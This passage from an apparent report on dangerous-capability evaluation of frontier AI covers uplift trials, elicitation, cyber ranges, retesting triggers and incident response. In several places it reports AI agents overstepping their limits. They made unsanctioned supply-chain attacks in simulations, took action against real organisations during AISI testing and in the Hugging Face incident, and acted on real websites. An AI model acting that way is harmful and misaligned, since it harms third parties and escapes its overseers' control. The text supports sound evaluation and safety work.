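The secondary results mostly favoured AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The gap was wider and statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, although excluding people after random assignment can introduce bias. The share of people who reached each step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

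The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one is unlikely, but AI may not have helped at all.

After the laboratory work ended, the researchers also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target. The change was fair because the reason for it applied to both groups, and the researchers made it before learning who was in which group.

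### What the null result covers

When novices with a little training in AI work alone for eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 models is unlikely to multiply the share who complete the core tasks by more than about 2.6. That would be a better summary of this trial than "AI doesn't help beginners make viruses".

Trained biologists may be much better than novices at noticing when a model is wrong and asking the right follow-up question. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so they didn't test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. They warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, or what people could do with AI that has extra tools built around it.

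The trial used models from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. The models changed during the trial because participants got access to each new release from the three companies. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. We can't infer from the null result how either would have performed over the full eight weeks, let alone how Astra would perform.

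### Keeping part of an old result

The trial's last session was in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results the following February. That month, Anthropic (2026) described the wider problem when it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's models could now pass most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

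Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, which is sensible for a company that is unsure about its own model. But it found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

OpenAI was in much the same position with Astra in September. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four High tests in biology, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. As a precaution, it treats the model as High, and it says further laboratory studies might change its mind.

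Writing down the mechanism can keep evaluators from having to discard a whole trial whenever a new model comes out, though it won't remove this ambiguity. For AI to help a novice in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, the novice had to ask a useful question, the model had to give a correct answer, and the novice had to recognise that it was correct and carry it out by hand. The researchers found signs of trouble throughout. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models often gave the wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to show than to describe.

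These findings will go out of date at different rates. The wrong sequences and reagents come from the model, so that finding may be out of date as soon as a better model appears. Evaluators can check this in a day or so by giving the new model the same kinds of question. People's skill at asking questions will change more gradually as they get used to AI. The difficulty of learning a manual technique depends mostly on the person and the laboratory, so that finding should last longer, unless someone finds a much better way to teach the technique, such as augmented reality guidance. The success rate of the group without AI doesn't depend on any model, so it remains a useful baseline for similar people in a similar laboratory.

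If a new model gets the reagents right, evaluators can no longer rely on the old result for DNA assembly. They could run a shorter trial of that task alone, which might finish before the model is obsolete. If the model makes the same mistakes, the old result is still informative about that step.

This works only if the account of the mechanism is right. Hong and colleagues offer their explanations as hypotheses, and some of their evidence fits poorly with a simple version of them. For instance, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. A later trial could test whether poor questions were the problem by having an expert write some of the participants' prompts.

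Evidence that a model can do something also tends to last longer than evidence that it can't. OpenAI told the software's makers about the flaws Astra found, so those attacks should stop working, but we'll still know that a model of this kind can find such flaws. We can infer much less about Astra's successors from its failure on Irregular's hardest challenges.

### Threats that nobody has listed

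One objection is that evaluators who start from a list of threats will miss whatever isn't on it. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this objection. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had considered attacks on its own infrastructure, including by models that bypass its controls, but the agents in the incident attacked another company without being asked.

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test for this kind of behaviour. The institute asked models only to complete a cyber evaluation, used another AI system to simulate the environment, and turned off Astra's cyber classifiers. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. But in OpenAI's own test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra had behaved better than Sol. A claim about which model behaves better therefore needs to specify the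 context, as a claim about ability does.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can trace to severe harm and measure, so its criteria exclude any danger that nobody understands. For dangers that it understands only partly, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, it keeps a list of "Research Categories" that it reviews periodically. The list helps with threats that people have thought of but can't yet measure, though it doesn't help much with those that nobody has thought of.

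Evaluators can catch some of these by fixing the outcome and leaving the mechanism open. Irregular gives a model a goal that testers can verify, without deciding in advance how the model should reach it. The AI Security Institute did something similar with Zero Energy, and the models found routes it hadn't intended. This method only covers outcomes that someone has thought of. To find others, evaluators need to spend some of their time exploring what a model does and reading its logs without a claim to test, much as Patton's team watched for side effects in Minnesota. When they find something strange, they can write a new claim about it and test that.

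Leaving the threats unwritten wouldn't solve the problem either, because anyone who chooses tests already has some idea of what could go wrong, and writing it down lets other people see what is missing. But some of these lists are dangerous to publish. OpenAI has developed three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different attacker, and it shares them only with selected outsiders because the details might help someone carry them out. That is reasonable, but it means very few people can notice what OpenAI has left out.

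## Specifying the system under test and drawing out its best performance

Once evaluators have written down the claim they want to test, they need to describe the system they're testing just as carefully. Suppose they report that a model broke into a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. Other evaluators can't repeat the test, or work out what the result means for a real attack, without knowing the model's version, what tools it had and how long it could keep trying.

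### What to record

| What to record | Which way it moves the score |
|---|---|
| Model version, including extra training and reasoning settings | Newer versions and more reasoning usually raise it; extra training can raise or lower it |
| Scaffold | A better one raises it, sometimes by a lot |
| Tools | Useful ones raise it |
| Internet access | Raises it, sometimes only because the model looks up the answer |
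| Token and time budget | A bigger budget raises it until the model stops making progress |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the chance of at least one success but not the average success rate |
| Safeguards | Switching them on lowers it |
| Expert help | Raises it |
| Grading | Partial credit raises it, and so does counting only the best of several answers |

Evaluators can report a model's average success rate or whether it succeeded at least once, and the gap between these measures grows with the number of attempts. In the attacks that Irregular simulated, Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is the relevant measure for attackers who can keep trying unnoticed, and the average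 rate is the relevant one for attackers whose first failure would raise the alarm.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times and the older one three. But if the two were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the older one failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

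The same attempts can get different scores depending on how they are graded. The AI Security Institute found that the older checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so someone could truthfully report its score as 69% with partial credit or 30% with pass-or-fail grading. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never took over the network, so it would score 50% or 0%. It's best to record both scores to show how far a model got and whether it finished.

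Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that safeguards can make a capable model look harmless. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should therefore test it with its safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how often outsiders can query a public model may leave them with too few runs for a reliable result.

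Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic but also more dangerous. The AI Security Institute used to give agents access so that they had the same tools as an attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that a few agents used this access to act against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming. A model might score lower under the new controls than under the old ones, so evaluators need to record which controls were in place.

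### Measuring the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score evaluators measure and the score a capable user could eventually get. Evaluators can't measure this gap directly, because someone may later find a better scaffold, but they can measure how much the score rises when they put more effort into elicitation.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold for all of them. Each model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. It could also summarise its earlier work when its context window filled, and submit up to 999 answers. The researchers compared the scores at these budgets with scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations.

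On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, increasing the number of tokens from 64,000 to 5 million raised the average score by 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, an increase from 1 million to 10 million raised the average score by 11.7 points, though the gain varied a lot between models and the researchers used only 12 problems. More tokens hardly helped on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. They also added little on two software benchmarks, but evaluators already run those with millions of tokens.

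Letting models retry questions improved scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. So evaluators need to consider what feedback a real user would have. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result. A biology test that corrects the model immediately would therefore overstate how much the model could help.

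The gap can be large in cybersecurity. When the AI Security Institute and Irregular raised their limits, as they report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks fell only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so within the range tested,

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

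where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

This is still cheap for an attacker. At the 50-million-token limit, the institute's runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

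To help evaluators decide when to stop raising the token budget, Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high with a very small budget, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone who used the model efficiently, but a determined attacker might spend more. To find the model's limits, evaluators should look for the budget at which it stops solving new tasks. *More compute, more capability* describes the institute's attempt to work out such "minimum informative budgets".

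Researchers disagree about how the gap changes over time. The institute finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. It also finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period, so evaluators needn't raise the token budget indefinitely. But both find that the largest useful budget has grown, so a budget that was more than enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

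Extra training can also draw out abilities, though it can damage them. Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained three small open models on scheduling and programming problems, using two methods with the same amount of computation. The results ranged from a gain of 25.6 percentage points to a loss of 10. One model went from solving two-thirds of the problems at one difficulty level to solving none. Henry used only five problems per level, ran most experiments only once, and tested models far smaller than Astra, so the exact figures mean little. But they show why evaluators should keep the score from before any extra training, because a clumsy attempt to strengthen a model could make it look safer.

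Evaluators can also overestimate a model. If they tune a scaffold on the test tasks, it may work only on those tasks. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing. An agent may also get a high score by cheating, so someone has to read the logs of the best runs.

All of this takes time, and outside evaluators often have very little. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low score after two days of work is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after two months, so the record should include how long the evaluators had and how many approaches they tried.

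### A standard scaffold and the best one

Evaluators can deal with this gap in two ways. They can give every model the same scaffold and budget, so that a change in the score comes from a change in the model. Or they can build the best possible setup for each model, to estimate what a capable user could get out of it.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on its scaffold. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, and players have to work out both the rules and the goal. It measures reasoning, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds used by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses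 long conversations.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Standard scaffold (%) | Adapted scaffold (%) |
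|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

If ARC Prize had published only the standard score for GPT-6 Astra and only the adapted score for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model would have seemed to gain 37.3 percentage points, when it gained 7.6 on the standard scaffold. If ARC Prize had published only the adapted scores, there would have seemed to be almost no progress, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the top of the scale. Readers who saw only the standard scores would think that GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 30% of a test that it can complete perfectly.

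Reasoning effort also mattered less with the adapted scaffold. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted scaffold, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. An evaluator who measured the effect of reasoning effort on only one scaffold would be misled about its effect on the other.

When these results came out, some people treated the standard score as the true one. The title of an article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the scaffold, or harness. But the scaffold can't solve the puzzles without a model. It also made the test cheaper to run, as ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the standard 62.7% result and about $19,000 on the 99.9% result with the scaffold. If this had been a test of hacking, criminals would have good reason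 to use the scaffold.

A fixed scaffold isn't perfectly neutral, because one that drops hidden reasoning between requests may hold back some models more than others. A fixed token limit can also make progress look slower. When the AI Security Institute raised its usual limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, which shortened the estimated doubling time for task length by more than a third.

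The best available scaffold has a different weakness because its quality depends on the evaluators. If this year's team is better than last year's, the score will rise even if the model hasn't changed. A company that prefers a low score can also stop looking for improvements early, and outsiders can't tell which scaffolds it didn't try.

Evaluators need both the standard score and the best score, and should report them separately. Averaging the two results for GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 85%, which describes neither system. The standard score better shows whether models are improving, but the best score is more relevant to decisions about safeguards because attackers won't limit themselves to the standard scaffold. Even the best score may be too low, which is one reason to add a margin when setting an alert level.

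Few criminals have an expert team to build scaffolds for them, so the best score may be unfairly pessimistic. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at the whole range of budgets, because scores at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could do and scores at low budgets show what almost anyone could do. This resolves most of the problem, but one skilled person can build a scaffold, and once someone publishes it, beginners can use it too.

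### Reading the Zero Energy report

The AI Security Institute built its early cyber ranges as chains of planted weaknesses for a model to find and exploit in turn. In April 2026, after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the institute said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for telling the best models apart, and promised harder ones. Zero Energy is the hardest so far, and both Astra models solved it.

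The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup in detail. The models started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords for it. They had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The institute gave them only this goal, so they had to do their own security research and build or repair their own tools.

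GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). With only 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate still extends down to about 74%. When a test is too easy for success rates to separate models, as it was here, evaluators can still compare them on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on both, with a median run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

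The result depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, so the 2.5-million-token limit the institute uses for shorter tasks would have stopped that run less than 4% of the way through. An evaluator who applied that limit to Zero Energy would probably have concluded that the model couldn't break into a hardened network.

What the result says about real attacks depends on three conditions in particular.

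**The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.** We can therefore conclude that the models can break into this network and that someone who got past the safeguards could use that ability, but not that an ordinary customer could do the same with the public version.

The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. The result therefore applies best to organisations that install good security software and then leave it unattended, for instance at weekends. A median run of 15 hours might give an alert security team time to notice, but the test can't show whether it would. The April plans included ranges with real-time responses to attacks, which could settle the question.

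A misconfigured router treated connections from the starting computer as if they came from inside the network, so the model could reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result therefore supports a claim about what an attacker could do after getting that far, but it doesn't show that the models could have got there by themselves. The institute could test this by fixing the router and running the range again. Until then, it would be wrong to dismiss the whole result or to describe it as a complete attack from outside.

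The report lists other conditions that made the attack easier. The institute had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Most organisations use the cloud, which could make an attack on their networks either easier or harder.

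Other conditions held the models back. The institute says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra can hardly score higher on Zero Energy, but with more help it might succeed faster or against a harder network. Because some conditions helped the models and others hindered them, the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what they could do to a real company.

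### A sample record

The record below is for an invented test of the claim that a small gang could use a model to lock a hospital's patient records. It has one column for the standard setup and one for the best setup the evaluators could find.

| Field | Standard run | Best-performance run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint saved on March 3, maximum reasoning effort | Same |
| Scaffold | Standard scaffold, unchanged since last year | Best of four, chosen on separate practice tasks over three weeks |
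| Tools | Command line and Python | Same, plus common hacking tools and up to eight subagents |
| Internet access | None | Saved copies of public web pages, with no live connection |
| Budget per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 100 million tokens or 48 hours; success rate still rising at the limit |
| Attempts | 10, all finished | 10, of which 9 finished and 1 crashed |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Expert help | None | None |
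| Grading | Pass if the records are locked; steps completed reported separately | Same |
| Target and defences | Simulated hospital with automatic protection and no security team | Same |
| Known errors | None found | One server had an unintended weak password, which 2 successful attempts used |
| Result | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10, counting the crash as a failure; 4 of 10 if the 2 attempts that used the weak password also count as failures |
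| Conclusion | For comparison with earlier models on the same setup | The model can sometimes lock the records without human help if nobody is watching; a larger budget might raise the success rate |

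## Deciding when to test again

The invented hospital record describes one system on the day of the test. Six months later, the company may have retrained the model, built it a better scaffold or opened it to more customers, and must decide whether the old result is still valid. Testing again after every change would be safest, but a thorough round takes weeks of skilled work, and Hong and colleagues needed a summer for one laboratory trial. So developers use triggers, which are easily checked signs that a thorough round is due.

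### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Bigger training runs, before they finish | Better algorithms, scaffolds and tools | Almost nothing, because developers already count it |
| Elapsed time | Gradual gains from any source, including ones nobody noticed | Jumps between test dates | A full round on schedule, even if little has changed |
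| A jump in general capability | Gains from every kind of training | Gains in one dangerous skill that hardly move the average | A short set of automated tests for each model |
| A new scaffold or tool | Gains from products the company builds around an unchanged model | Scaffolds that outsiders build and keep to themselves | A rerun of the old tests for each major product |
| Wider access | New kinds of user, and safeguards that no longer apply | Improvements in the model | Fresh tests of the safeguards, and time to rethink who might attack |
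| An incident | Behaviour and attacks that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody detects | Unpredictable, and sometimes weeks of halted work |

A company decides when to launch products and widen access, so it can test first. Testing first matters most when the company plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Wider access may also need less work than the other triggers because the model is no more capable than before. Evaluators can often keep the old capability scores and test only the safeguards.

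Scaffolds built by outsiders are harder to deal with, because a company may not hear of one until somebody publishes it. The gain from a scaffold can be large, as it was for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The best protection is to test at regular intervals with the best scaffold available at the time.

General capability is a reasonable trigger for testing if an organisation can test only a few models. In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was concentrating on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capabilities. But an average can hide differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts Astra at the top of a general capabilities index, with a score of 166, even though it led only on mathematics and not on software engineering. Someone worried about cyberattacks would do better to watch a few automated tests of cyber skills.

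### What companies have promised

Anthropic used to have an unusually exact rule for deciding when to run full testing again. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first ran a quick assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if its scores on automated tests in the risky fields had risen as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would have raised them, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had built up. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure those improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, ordered a full test for other reasons.

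Anthropic aimed to finish full testing within about a month. Staff also had to make an informal forecast of how much scores would rise before the next round through further training and better elicitation. If a model scored just below a threshold, the officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the company strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic replaced this rule in 2026. Under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of what has changed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company could pose significant new risks. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research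 automatically counts as one that could pose such risks.

The new version deals more clearly with internal models, and its interval of three to six months is no longer than the old six-month limit. But Anthropic gives no number for "significantly more capable", and the 30 days start only when the company decides that an internal model qualifies. The reports must include evaluation results, but the policy sets no separate schedule for running the evaluations, so a new report could rely partly on old tests.

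*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies and found that only Anthropic had set its testing schedule by both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to test at least every six months. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on this point because they didn't commit to a regular schedule. The grades covered only written commitments, so some companies may test more often than they promise.

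These promises now have some legal weight. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. In California, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. A promise is much easier to enforce if it includes a date or a number. A regulator can check whether six months have passed, but would struggle to prove that a company was wrong to call a new model only slightly more capable. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their rules vague, since vague rules are harder to enforce.

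### Why counting compute isn't enough

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It's an attractive trigger for retesting because a developer knows the number in advance, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for identifying the most advanced models. A company that tested only models above that threshold would have skipped most of the year's Claude models.

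Outsiders would find such a rule hard to apply anyway, because public estimates of these models' compute have usually been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So compute may help regulators identify which companies could build a dangerous model, even if it doesn't show which models are dangerous.

In version 2.2, Anthropic partly solved this problem by using "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute. If a new model does as well as the old one would have done with four times the compute, it has four times the effective compute, even if the whole gain came from a better algorithm.

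This makes a big difference to how often the trigger goes off. In version 3.1, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At those rates, the time needed for a fourfold increase is

raw compute: 12 × ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 15 months

effective compute: 12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

The six-month limit would therefore come first. But if progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in 3.8 months. A company that relied only on the calendar would then test too late. Using both triggers is worthwhile because either can be the slower one.

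Effective compute can miss capability gains made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic defined it by comparison with pretrained models and planned to track it during pretraining. A lot of recent progress has come from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so anyone who looked only at pretraining would have seen no reason to test o3. But o3's capability score was 149, while GPT-4o's was 127.

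Pretraining loss could still be a useful early trigger for retesting, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and it has kept falling while scores on many benchmarks have reached their maximum. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, which OpenAI measured on its own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A company that sees a change like this should bring its next tests forward, even though the loss doesn't show which abilities have improved.

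OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the more ambitious proposal that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that companies could game such a limit. For instance, they could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text. Gaming matters less for a company that is only scheduling its own tests, since it has little to gain from fooling itself, but it would matter again if a regulator made the tests compulsory.

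### Setting an alert level

An alert level is a score below the threshold, set in advance, that triggers fuller testing before a model can reach the threshold itself. To choose one, evaluators have to estimate how much better the company's models could get before the next results come in.

Suppose a company will need stronger safeguards once a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Suppose also that the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The AI Security Institute's February estimate for cyber tasks was slower, at 4.7 months, and the next section explains how evaluators arrive at such figures. With a doubling time of *d* months and *t* months until the next results,

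alert level = threshold / (margin × 2^(*t*/*d*))

The margin allows for the elicitation gap. A margin of 1.5 means that a capable user might get the model to complete tasks 1.5 times as long as the evaluators could.

| Months until the next results | Growth in task length | Alert level, no margin (hours) | Alert level, margin of 1.5 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 times | 18.5 | 12.3 |
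| 6 | 3.2 times | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 3.8 times | 10.4 | 6.9 |

The rows for three and six months assume that results arrive as soon as testing starts. If testing takes a month, as Anthropic planned, a company that tests every six months should use the seven-month row. It should add more time if it would keep working on the model while building any new safeguards needed after an alert.

In version 2.2, Anthropic had an alert level of this kind for its thresholds on automating AI research. Once a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company would start testing for the full threshold. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model that can just manage eight-hour tasks is about 8.4 months away from 40-hour tasks, which is a comfortable warning.

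The doubling time may not stay constant. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a company with an alert level of 12.6 hours would have three months' warning instead of the six it expected.

Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. The AI Security Institute saw a jump between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy. A company can learn little about its next model from the average trend, so it should give every major new model at least a quick test, even if the last full round was recent.

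The margin of 1.5 is also fairly small. When the AI Security Institute raised its token limit, the best models could reliably complete tasks seven times as long. With a margin of seven and six months between results, the alert level would be 1.8 hours, which the best models have already passed. A margin of 1.5 therefore makes sense only for evaluators who have already used a large budget and a good scaffold.

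Finally, evaluators have to be able to measure task length at the alert level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that this is becoming difficult. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older test as mostly saturated, with scores so high that its estimates of how long a task models can complete half the time are unreliable. A low alert level is easier to measure because it needs shorter tasks. It will also trigger more unnecessary full tests, but a few of these are acceptable for thresholds this serious.

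### After an incident

An incident is the only trigger that can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, partly because of the incident and partly because of early results from Astra.

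AISI had a similar problem later that month. It had been testing what models could do for an attacker under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI doesn't believe anyone was harmed.

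If each run independently has an 8% chance of showing a behaviour, ten runs have a 43% chance of missing it. So evaluators who see nothing alarming in a small test have learned very little about rare behaviour. AISI also wasn't watching these runs live, and found the problem only when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

After an incident, evaluators should change the tests as well as repeat them. AISI identified several things that may have contributed: it hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people, the tasks were close to impossible, and the agents were more persistent than it expected. Evaluators could turn each of these into a context-mechanism-outcome statement and test it in a sealed simulation. They could give only some agents an explicit prohibition, or compare impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones. If the prohibition works,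 developers can add it to their instructions; otherwise they will have to rely more on containment.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. AISI (2026) argued in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic went further that month and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

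These precautions are sensible, but they change the system under test. AISI had given agents internet access because attackers have it. A model that does worse without it may be just as dangerous as before. Evaluators have judged the old setup unsafe, so they can't return to it to measure the effect. They could compare the model's performance under the old and new controls on harmless research tasks, or give the model saved copies of the web pages an attacker would use. Until they do, they should treat a lower score under tighter controls as weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

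Live monitoring affects the results too. If OpenAI's system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. A run stopped partway is neither a success nor a failure, so evaluators should decide beforehand how to count it. OpenAI's monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so enough computing for 120 unmonitored runs covers about 100 monitored ones.

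The pauses leave a gap in the evidence. AISI's pause lasted about two months. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in that time, enough to use up the whole elicitation margin in the earlier example. An evaluator who has to stop testing should lower the alert level for the missing months, or ask the developer to hold back new models until testing resumes.

### Evidence from real attacks

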